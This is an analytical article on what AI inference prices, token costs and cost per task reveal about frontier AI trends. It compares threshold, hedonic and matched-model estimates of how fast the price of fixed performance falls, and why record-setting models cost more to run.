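# What inference prices and cost per task reveal about frontier AI trends

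## AI prices and leading indicators

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, while training is the computation that creates the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell inference at posted prices, and researchers measure how much inference a model needs to reach a given test score or finish a given task. These figures are public and change every few weeks, while the companies publish little about models still in training, so forecasters have a reason to use prices to predict the future of AI. Whether they can depends first on what the prices measure.

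### Tokens and rate cards

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Rate cards list prices per million tokens before discounts, with separate prices for input (what the buyer sends), output (what the model generates) and cached input (text that the seller's machines have recently processed and can reuse). In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* priced GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices for the competing model, but $0.20 for cached input.

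OpenAI and Anthropic both charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and much of the reason is the hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) splits inference into two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. During decode, they generate output one token at a time and fetch the model's parameters from memory again at every step, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates from this difference that input should cost about a third as much as output. The companies' input price is only a fifth of their output price, so either the hardware has changed or they don't set the ratio by cost alone.

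Prefill produces a store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the model uses while it writes. If the next request opens with the same text, such as the same instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation, the seller can reuse the cache instead of processing that text again. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) identifies this repeated processing as the largest avoidable cost when many requests share an opening, which is why cached input sells at a twentieth of the normal input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. On GPT-6.2 Astra, writing text to the cache for thirty minutes costs $10 per million tokens, compared with $8 for normal input. Caching saves money after one reuse, since writing the text once and reading it once costs $10.40, while sending it twice without caching costs $16.

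Output now includes a lot of text that the buyer never sees. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, and sellers bill these reasoning tokens at the output rate, whether the buyer sees a summary of the working or nothing. Reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and for 312 of 348 in a sample in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. If the buyer sets the output cap too low, the model can reach it before writing an answer, and the buyer still pays for the reasoning.

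A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a request with 500 tokens of fresh input, 2,000 of cached input, 3,000 of reasoning and a 300-token answer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, all the input costs about half a cent, the visible answer 1.2 cents and the reasoning, which users don't read, 12 cents, or nearly nine tenths of the bill. Buyers can also adjust the model's reasoning effort, and OpenAI says reasoning can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so the cost per question varies even when the list price doesn't change.

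### List price, serving cost, cost per task and total spending

People use "the price of AI" to mean at least four different quantities. The list price is the published rate, but many buyers pay a different one. Anthropic, for example, gives a 50% discount on batches of work that can wait, charges double for faster output on some models, and negotiates volume discounts case by case.

The seller's cost per token is what the machines cost per second divided by the tokens they produce per second. Output rises steeply with the number of customers sharing a machine, because the machine reads the model's parameters from memory only once to write a token for each of them. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the parameters), for users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. In the simplified version, a batch takes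 about 0.87 seconds plus half a millisecond per user. The rack produces about 11,000 tokens a second with 10 users and about 630,000 with 800, which makes the cost per token 55 times lower. Past roughly 870 users, the arithmetic units are full and the gain stops. Real racks are slower, by more than a third at the top end according to Epoch AI's calibration.

The cost per token also rises with the length of the prompt and the answer, because the machine rereads each user's private cache for every token it writes. *SnowballCost* (2026) gives the total cost of these reads as proportional to (input length × output length) + (output length² ÷ 2). For a 1,000-token prompt, a 10,000-token answer costs four times as much per token in cache reads as a 1,000-token answer, though the buyer pays the same list price per token for both. Model design also affects the cost. *Inference economics of language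 models* gives an example in which a million output tokens require 36 petabytes of cache reads, which cost $6.06 on a chip that rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much cache per token as Mistral Large 2 and, according to the paper, should be about six times cheaper to run at low speed.

Buyers care about the cost of a finished task. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens of each type by that type's rate and adding the results. For a task, the total must include every step and every failed attempt. Anthropic prices a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, at $0.705, including $0.08 of machine time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the session costs $0.525. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the buyer's cost without changing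 token prices.

Headline prices can also hide a large cut. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that Claude Fable 5.1 launched at Fable 5's prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, but with cached input down from $1 to $0.25. Coding agents work in many steps and resend their whole history at each one. For them, he puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of token spending and the effective price cut at 70% to 75%. Cache reads must make up a far lower share of spending in short sessions, since they account for 2 of the 52.5 cents in Anthropic's worked example.

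Total spending multiplies the cost of a task by the number of tasks people buy, and it can climb while the list price drops. An invented customer shows how:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million output tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Seller's cost of serving a million | $6 | $2 |
| Tokens per finished task | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Buyer's cost per task | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Tasks bought | 1,000 | 3,000 |
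| Total spending | $200 | $900 |

The list price has halved, but the new model reasons for longer, so each task costs 50% more. The customer also gives it three times as many tasks because it can do more kinds of work, so spending rises to 4.5 times its previous level. Despite the price cut, the seller's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving, has risen from 40% to 60%.

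Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that routes its customers' requests to many labs' models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that token volume on the gateway rose 59% in July 2026 while spending rose 37%, so the average price per token fell 13.6%. The whole fall came from buyers switching models; with June's mix of models, the average would have stayed flat. The average price of OpenAI's tokens fell 42% in a month because GPT-5-Nano, the lowest-priced of the GPT-5 models, accounted for 85% of the company's growth in volume. Vercel values every request at list price, so these figures don't reflect negotiated discounts.

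Other average prices can also fall because buyers move to cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the effective price US businesses pay per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. Around the end of that period, frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month, which may explain part of the fall. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) notes that no one token price captures all activity.

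### Benchmark scores, the frontier and annual factors

Forecasters who want to connect prices with capability usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. A model's score is most often the percentage of tasks it gets right. The frontier is the best performance of any model released by a given date. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports scores of 49.1% for its Fable 5.2, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so Fable 5.2 is at the frontier among those three. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2, with 53.9% to 51.4%.

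Different models lead AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, depending on how it is scored. Fable 5.2 has the best score against a grading rubric, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at half the list price, has the best Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic also ran most of these tests at each model's highest reasoning effort, and the scores don't show how much was spent to achieve them.

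The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the frontier on this index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Capability on this scale grows by adding points, but prices shrink by multiplying, so price trends are naturally described by an annual factor, the number of times by which something grows or shrinks in a year.

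The price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling roughly 47% every quarter. At that rate, 53% of the price remains after three months and 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, after a year, so the price is about 13 times lower. For any two dates, the annual factor is (old price ÷ new price)^(1 ÷ years between them). Percentages are a poor guide to fast declines because a 90% fall and a 95% fall sound alike, but the first makes a thing 10 times cheaper and the second 20 times. Epoch AI also expresses growth as a doubling time. For example, chip performance per dollar improves 1.49 times a year, so it doubles every 1.7 years (log 2 ÷ log 1.49).

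Annualized price declines can mislead when they come from short windows. The average token price on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, which would make tokens nearly six times cheaper if it continued for twelve months. But July's rate was not typical of the months before or after it. The price had risen almost 20% in May and held steady in June, so the July fall only returned it to about its April level. It then dropped steeply, to 43.3% of the April level in the chart that Woolf reproduces from Vercel's October edition. Ramp's 41% fall has a related problem because it is measured from a peak.

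### What makes an indicator lead

Economists classify indicators by their timing. Leading indicators move before the thing they are used to predict, as building permits move before construction. Coincident indicators move with it, as payrolls do with output, and lagging indicators move after it, as unemployment does when firms lay people off months after sales drop. AI prices can be any of these, depending on what they are compared with. A new model's list price appears on the same day as the model, so it is at best a coincident indicator of that model's capability. The price at which small models match last year's best score necessarily lags the frontier, though it might well lead the number of businesses that use AI.

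A price is a leading indicator of capability only if it changes before capability does, and early enough to give useful warning. Fable 5.2 launched with a 20% cut in input and output prices and a FrontierCode score 16.7 points above Fable 5.1's. The announcement was useful to buyers, but the price cut and the score came out on the same day, so the price could not have helped anyone forecast the score.

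The relation between price and capability must also be stable. Reasoning models more than doubled the yearly gain on Epoch AI's index, partly by using more tokens on each question, so a relation between capability and token prices fitted before September 2024 would soon have changed. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to capability. OpenAI has announced that the price of its Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra will double on March 1, 2027, from three to six times the standard rate, for the same model. Shortages could also raise prices across the market, since Epoch AI estimates that token demand is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve it 3.4-fold.

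Finally, the indicator must predict data that nobody used to find it. AI has few years of price history and many price series, so some will track capability by luck. The test is to fit the relation on data up to some date, forecast the later data, and compare the errors with those of a simple baseline forecast. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the baseline is a straight line that rises 14 points a year. A price series adds nothing to that baseline unless its forecasts are more accurate, even if it correlated well with the index in the past.

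How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the forecast, and people try to make three different kinds from prices. The most ambitious is a forecast of what the best model will be able to do in a year or two, including things no model can do today at any price. Prices are least directly connected to this kind, because capabilities that don't exist yet have no price.

A more modest forecast estimates when an existing capability will become cheap. If a task costs $50 today and a business would automate it at $1, the wait in years is log 50 divided by the log of the factor by which the cost falls each year. That comes to about a year and a half if the cost falls 13-fold a year, and a little over three and a half years if it falls 3-fold. The estimate holds only if the cost keeps falling at the same rate.

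Others want to know the rate of efficiency progress, or how quickly the computing needed for a given result shrinks. Forecasters care about it because the same improvements could make larger training runs and longer reasoning affordable. A falling price is only indirect evidence of this progress, since it also reflects cheaper hardware and changes in the seller's margin. Epoch AI's figure for chips is 1.49 times more performance per dollar each year. If the price of a fixed level of model performance falls 13-fold in a year, better chips account for a small part of the drop, and the remaining factor of nearly nine comes from software, smaller models and thinner margins.

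## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, although the researchers used many of the same price lists. Most of the spread comes from what they chose to compare. Companies release new models every few weeks, so anyone comparing this year's price with last year's must first decide what counts as the same product. There are three common ways to do that.

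### Three methods and an invented market

The most direct way to measure price change is to follow each model's own price. A matched-model index does this by averaging the ratio of new price to old price, usually with a geometric mean, across all models on sale in both of two months. A newly released model has no earlier price to compare, so it counts only from its second month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index.

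A hedonic index compares models of equal quality instead. Economists developed it for goods like computers, where a new machine often costs as much as the one it replaces but does more. It needs a number for each model's quality and a regression of this form:

log(price) = α + β × quality + δₜ + error

Here β is how much one more unit of quality adds to the log of the price, and δₜ is the price level in month t after allowing for quality. The monthly change in δₜ is the quality-adjusted change in price.

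Threshold studies track the lowest price at each date among models that reach a chosen benchmark score. The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, and the slope gives the factor by which the price changes each year. Different models are the cheapest at different dates, so the threshold price can fall sharply even if no company cuts the price of any model.

A hypothetical example shows how much the three can differ. In year 1, models A, B and C are on sale at three prices, which their makers never change. In year 2, rivals release models D, E and F at the same three prices, each two units of quality better than the old model at that price.

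| Model | Quality | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 3 | $4 | $4 |
| D | 3 | not on sale | $1 |
| E | 4 | not on sale | $2 |
| F | 5 | not on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index shows no change, because A, B and C cost what they did before. A threshold study set at quality 3 shows a fourfold fall, from $4 in year 1 to $1 for D. The hedonic index shows a quality-adjusted fall of 29%, because the geometric mean price is $2 in both years while average quality rises from 2 to 3, and the regression on all nine prices estimates that one more unit of quality adds 41% to the price.

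The hedonic fall is much smaller than fourfold because A, B and C are still on the price list, and the regression gives each of them as much weight as a new model. If their makers withdrew them in year 2, the hedonic index would also show a fourfold fall. The threshold result also depends on which quality level is chosen. The price of quality 2 only halves, and quality 1 costs $1 in both years. Qualities 4 and 5 had no price in year 1, so they have no rate of decline.

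Each of these numbers is correct for some customers. A customer whose software works only with C saves nothing, while one who needs quality 3 and can buy from any seller saves 75%.

### The cheapest model above a score

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) is an early estimate of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. For each month, Appenzeller looked for the cheapest OpenAI, Anthropic or Llama model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 did, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a hosting company charged $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model with a similar score. That is a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold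 in twenty months, or about twelvefold a year.

A score of 42 on MMLU is a low bar, since random guessing would give a score of 25. Appenzeller used only this benchmark, and he warned that developers can train on its questions, by accident or on purpose.

In March 2025 Epoch AI applied the same method to six benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and human preferences between chatbots. Each record score on a benchmark became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch AI listed the models that scored at least that high and were cheaper than every earlier model that did, then fitted a line to their prices if there were at least four. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell 40-fold a year. Across all the thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

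The 900-fold annual decline is extrapolated from only four prices over seven months. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 and cost $7.50 per million tokens. The lowest price for at least that score fell to $6 in June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $2.19 in September with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $0.12 in December with Microsoft's small Phi 4. A line fitted to those prices falls nearly 900-fold if it continues for a year. But Phi 4 scored exactly 53%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at about three points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, it would not have qualified, and the next models to set new low prices would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. The same fit would then give a decline of about 150-fold a year.

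Epoch AI noted that the fastest declines had all begun after January 2024 and might not last. Excluding earlier data raised the median rate of decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

### The price of a whole test run

Price per token does not account for how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from its 2025 analysis for this reason, although they were setting the records by then.

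Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper from MIT, instead calculated the cost of a whole benchmark run by multiplying the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price on offer for that model. They took past prices from archived copies, dating from April 2024 to November 2025, of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. They counted each price change as a new observation. This gave them 138 observations of 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 observations of 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software.

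Their regression looks like a hedonic one:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The cost of an unchanged score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. Before fitting the equation, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They call the rest the Pareto frontier, the models that someone might sensibly choose at some budget. The method therefore combines the equation of a hedonic index with the selective sample of a threshold study.

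| Benchmark | Observations on the frontier | Annual fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 means that the price rose. The interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from costs rising by nearly half each year to costs falling 32-fold, so it is compatible with no progress. The estimate also misses any fall during the period in the price of cached input, a large part of the cost of a coding run, because Gundlach and colleagues had no record of old cache prices and applied current ones throughout.

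The slower rates for all models come from adding the equivalents of A, B and C, which better or cheaper models had already overtaken. The score level matters as it did in the invented market. In the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores the cost fell 31-fold a year, and in the lowest band only 1.7-fold. (The cost of running whichever model held the record went the other way, rising 3- to 18-fold a year depending on the benchmark.)

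Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's from 2025. They priced runs instead of tokens, covered a later period, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The number of models is probably important, given how much a single point on Phi 4's score changes the 900-fold line. The other two reasons are weaker. Pricing runs instead of tokens made a modest difference among models without reasoning. In the six of its own trends that Epoch AI checked, the largest gap was 200-fold a year for the cost of a run against 400-fold for the price per token. Only reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues included, could make that gap much wider. They also suggest that older studies caught unusually rapid change in the technology's first years, but Epoch AI's rates went up when it removed the first years.

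### New capabilities get cheaper fastest

Epoch AI returned to this question in September 2026 with a much larger set of results. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026, co-written with Emberson) tracked the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, using any model at any reasoning setting and token budget. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter from 2023 onwards, which is the 13-fold annual decline used earlier to work out waiting times. A shorter account of the results, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gave rates of 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, which also had the fastest decline in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

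In their lead example, the price fell much faster than average. By their estimate, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question at the end of January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year. The start date is uncertain because Epoch AI's capabilities index data lists o3's release as April 16, 2025. Starting from that date would raise the rate to more than 160-fold a year.

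One pricing decision may also explain part of the 725-fold drop in cost. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026 (Willison, 2026), a date that would fit "just under 18 months". If the four hundredths of a cent is Luna's cost at the reduced price, the cut accounts for a factor of 5, and everything else after o3 accounts for the remaining factor of 145.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses the o3 example to argue that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because frontier models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The price data only partly support this. Luna fits the argument because it is OpenAI's own model, but on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found open-weight models across most of the cheap and middle parts of the price-performance frontier, with closed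 models leading mainly at the highest scores.

The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly the longer ago a model first reached it, which is the more useful result for forecasting. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a capability, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down.

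Much of the gap between Epoch AI's two studies probably arises because prices fall fastest in the first months after a model reaches a level of performance. The 2025 study set its thresholds at record scores, so many of its price series began when a model set a record and covered only those first months. The 2026 average also includes older levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' 31-fold and 1.7-fold bands fit the same pattern, since models reached the high scores most recently. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 data prices fell faster after January 2024 even at levels that models had reached before then.

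A forecaster who extrapolates from a capability's first few months will greatly overestimate how far its cost will fall. If the cost kept falling 66% a quarter, it would fall about 5,600-fold in two years, compared with about 350-fold if the decline slowed steadily from the early rate to the later one.

### An index for the whole market

A threshold study tracks the price for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built an index like one a statistical agency might publish, which has to cover the models that most threshold studies leave out. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, with 4,605 benchmark scores. Prices are per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output.

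The index needs a measure of quality for every model, and no benchmark will do on its own. None of them covers every model, and the best models eventually get nearly everything right on the older ones. Zhu therefore estimates a single capability number for each model from all its scores, with a technique that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

logit(score of model m on benchmark k) = aₖ × (θₘ − dₖ) + error

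In this equation θₘ is the model's capability, dₖ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and aₖ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models serve as anchors. Zhu fits those first and holds their difficulties fixed, which puts models from 2024 and 2026 on the same scale even if they have few other benchmarks in common.

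From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 log points. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so all of the quality-adjusted fall came from new models being more capable, as in the invented market, where new models arrived at the old prices.

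Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the index in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. Models already on sale barely changed price in either month, so the matched-model index hardly moved. The hedonic index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

These figures come from Zhu's second version, published in November 2026. The first version gave a decline of 0.73 a year because it also covered August 2026. For that month only, Zhu collected prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly all the listings in the index changed at once. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero. The extra fall came from switching sources, so Zhu ended the period in July.

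The size of the hedonic fall also depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability numbers, which are estimates and quite imprecise for models with few scores. Ignoring these errors gives a fall of 0.89 a year. A standard correction, which pulls the least certain estimates towards the average of the models that entered in the same month, gives 0.75. The 0.51 figure comes from the method Zhu registered in advance, which draws twenty plausible values of each model's capability and combines the results. Zhu notes that this method understates the link between capability and price because it draws the values without using prices.

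A larger problem is contamination. A model trained on a benchmark's questions scores higher on that benchmark than its real capability warrants. Zhu looked for signs of this by checking whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years scored differently on the same anchor. They did on six of the nine anchors that allowed the test, including MMLU, the source of Appenzeller's tenfold figure, and GPQA Diamond, the source of the o3 example. This doesn't prove contamination, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

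Zhu then removed the six suspect anchors and estimated everything again. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new one, but the rate of decline did:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual fall with all ten anchors (log points) | Annual fall without the six suspects (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered method (plausible values) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
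| Standard correction | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Without the suspects, only the face-value estimate has an interval that excludes zero, and only just (0.04 to 0.72).

Rescoring models can sharply reduce the estimated rate of price decline without changing their ranking, because a hedonic index depends on the distances between capability scores. Taking the estimates at face value, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about one and a half standard deviations over the period, with or without the suspect anchors. But one more standard deviation of capability was associated with a price 1.00 log points higher with all ten anchors and only 0.48 higher without the suspect ones, so the index's adjustment for improved quality was about half as large. In the invented market, if a rescoring halved the price of a unit of quality and left the average gain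 unchanged, the 29% fall would shrink to 16%, even if no model overtook another.

Contamination also distorts threshold studies. A small model that has seen the questions can reach 75% on GPQA Diamond when it otherwise wouldn't, so the price of that score drops too soon. But contamination is unlikely to be the main reason prices fell so steeply. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of a fixed score fell faster on the mathematics benchmark than on GPQA Diamond, and Zhu's test didn't flag the mathematics benchmark.

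### Which rate answers which question

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Token prices of the same models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.07-fold | A customer who stays with one model |
| Zhu, hedonic | Token prices at equal capability, all models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4 across treatments and anchors) | A statistician adjusting AI spending for price |
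| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, frontier models | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 4.7- to 11.7-fold | A buyer who picks efficient models at any budget |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold (75 when new, 4.7 after two years) | A forecaster asking when an existing capability gets cheap |
| Appenzeller | Cheapest tokens above an MMLU score | Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | 10-fold | A historian of the first models |
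| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest tokens above record scores | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 | A historian of price falls after a record |

Tracking the whole market rather than the cheapest model explains less of the large gap between Zhu's 1.7-fold and Epoch AI's 13-fold declines than the invented market might suggest. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a capability cutoff. That price fell only 1.6-fold a year with the cutoff at the median for January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year with the cutoff at the 75th percentile.

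A more likely explanation is that token prices don't reflect the savings when a model reaches the same score with fewer tokens, while Roodman and Emberson's method does. Zhu's data on tokens per task cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, which is too few to test the 13-fold figure.

Zhu also had 2025 usage records for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. For these models, the hedonic index fell about 7-fold a year, and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its share of tokens. The records cover only one marketplace over one year, but they suggest that the main index falls slowly partly because it gives hundreds of little-used listings the same weight as popular ones.

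The choice of price index changes how much AI the economy seems to be getting. If spending on AI doubled in a year when prices moved as Zhu estimates, the matched-model index would imply that buyers got 2.1 times as much AI as before, while the hedonic index would imply 3.3 times as much.

In forecasting prices, how long models have had a capability can matter as much as the average rate of decline. At 13-fold a year, the $50 task from the earlier example would reach $1 in about a year and a half. Its price might instead follow the slowing path that Epoch AI found for test scores. In that case, it would reach $1 in about thirteen months if models have only just become able to do the task. If they could already do it two years ago, the price would fall at most 4.7-fold a year from now on and take at least two and a half years to reach $1.

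## The rising cost of the best performance

A model that sets a record score often costs more to run than the one it overtakes. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. In the same data, matching an existing score got roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Forecasting when a $50 task will cost $1 only makes sense if some model can already do the task.

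### How both trends can hold

Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose inference gets 10 times cheaper in a year, but improving the best score by 1% takes 100 times as much inference. If last year's record run cost $10, anyone can now repeat that score for $1. Setting the new record costs $100, 10 times what last year's record cost.

At the measured rates, this year's record score costs 3 to 18 times what last year's did when it was set, and last year's score has since become 5 to 10 times cheaper. A buyer today would therefore pay 15 to 180 times as much for the new record as for the old one.

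The 3- to 18-fold range is rough. Gundlach and colleagues used seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five each for SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics benchmark OTIS Mock AIME. With only five points, one unusually expensive model can change a slope a lot.

The cost per task of the top-scoring models both rose and fell in 2026. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which averages tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge, along with each model's average cost per task. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points at $3.25 a task, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 points at $1.78. In July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 took the lead with 61 points and cost 26% less than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 then reached 66 points at $3.76. About a week later, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6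 Astra had tied Fable 5.1 at around 40% of its cost per task. A few months of results can't overturn a trend measured over a year and a half, but they show that a new record sometimes costs less per task than the previous one.

### The cost of one more point

Computing per benchmark point is the extra inference a model uses divided by the points it gains, and can be measured in tokens, arithmetic operations or dollars. The Decoder reported that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $4,970 with Opus 4.8 and $9,940 with Fable 5, which scored 5.7% higher. That is a gain of about 3.5 points, so each extra point cost about $1,400, compared with an average of about $80 per point for Opus 4.8.

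The cost of better performance also rises within a single model when the buyer turns up its reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at five settings. At the lowest, it scored 58 on the index and wrote 13.1 million output tokens. At the highest, it scored 66 and wrote 143.7 million, 11 times as many. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and added $1.04 to a cost of $2.72 per task.

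Such figures are comparable only within one version of one test. Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 on September 1, 2026, to 53 on September 9. GPT-5.6 Sol's had fallen from 59 in July to 47 by the same date, so the index must have become harder. In October Artificial Analysis replaced about half the tests again, and GPT-6.1 Sol went from one point behind GPT-6 Astra to two. This halved the apparent price of each extra point, although neither model had changed.

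Points are also unequal units within a single test. Going from 50% to 60% is a gain of ten points and removes a fifth of the errors. Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of five points and removes half of them. The logit scale from Gundlach and colleagues' price regression reflects this:

| Rise in score | Right answers per wrong answer | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
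| 90% to 95% | 9 to 19 | 0.75 |

By this measure the five-point rise is nearly twice as large as the ten-point rise. The logit scale was chosen because a percentage can't go above 100, and because earlier studies had found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as computing grows. Logits turn that curve into a nearly straight line. But if some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, no model can reach 100% by answering correctly, and the last few points look harder than they are.

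### How much progress came from spending more

If records cost more each year, some of the progress on benchmarks may simply be money. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with two regressions:

logit(score) = α + β × time + error

logit(score) = α + β′ × time + γ × log(cost of the run) + error

β measures how fast scores rise, and β′ measures how fast they rise among models that cost the same to run. The drop from β to β′ is therefore the part of the trend associated with higher spending. The coefficients agree with the paper's own rates of price decline only if the logarithm is base ten, so γ is the gain associated with spending ten times as much.

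They ran both on the cost-efficient models of their Pareto frontier, and again on the few models that set records:

| Benchmark | Sample | Observations | Logits per year | Logits per year at equal cost | Logits per tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Cost-efficient | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Cost-efficient | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
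| OTIS Mock AIME | Record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | −1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Cost-efficient | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

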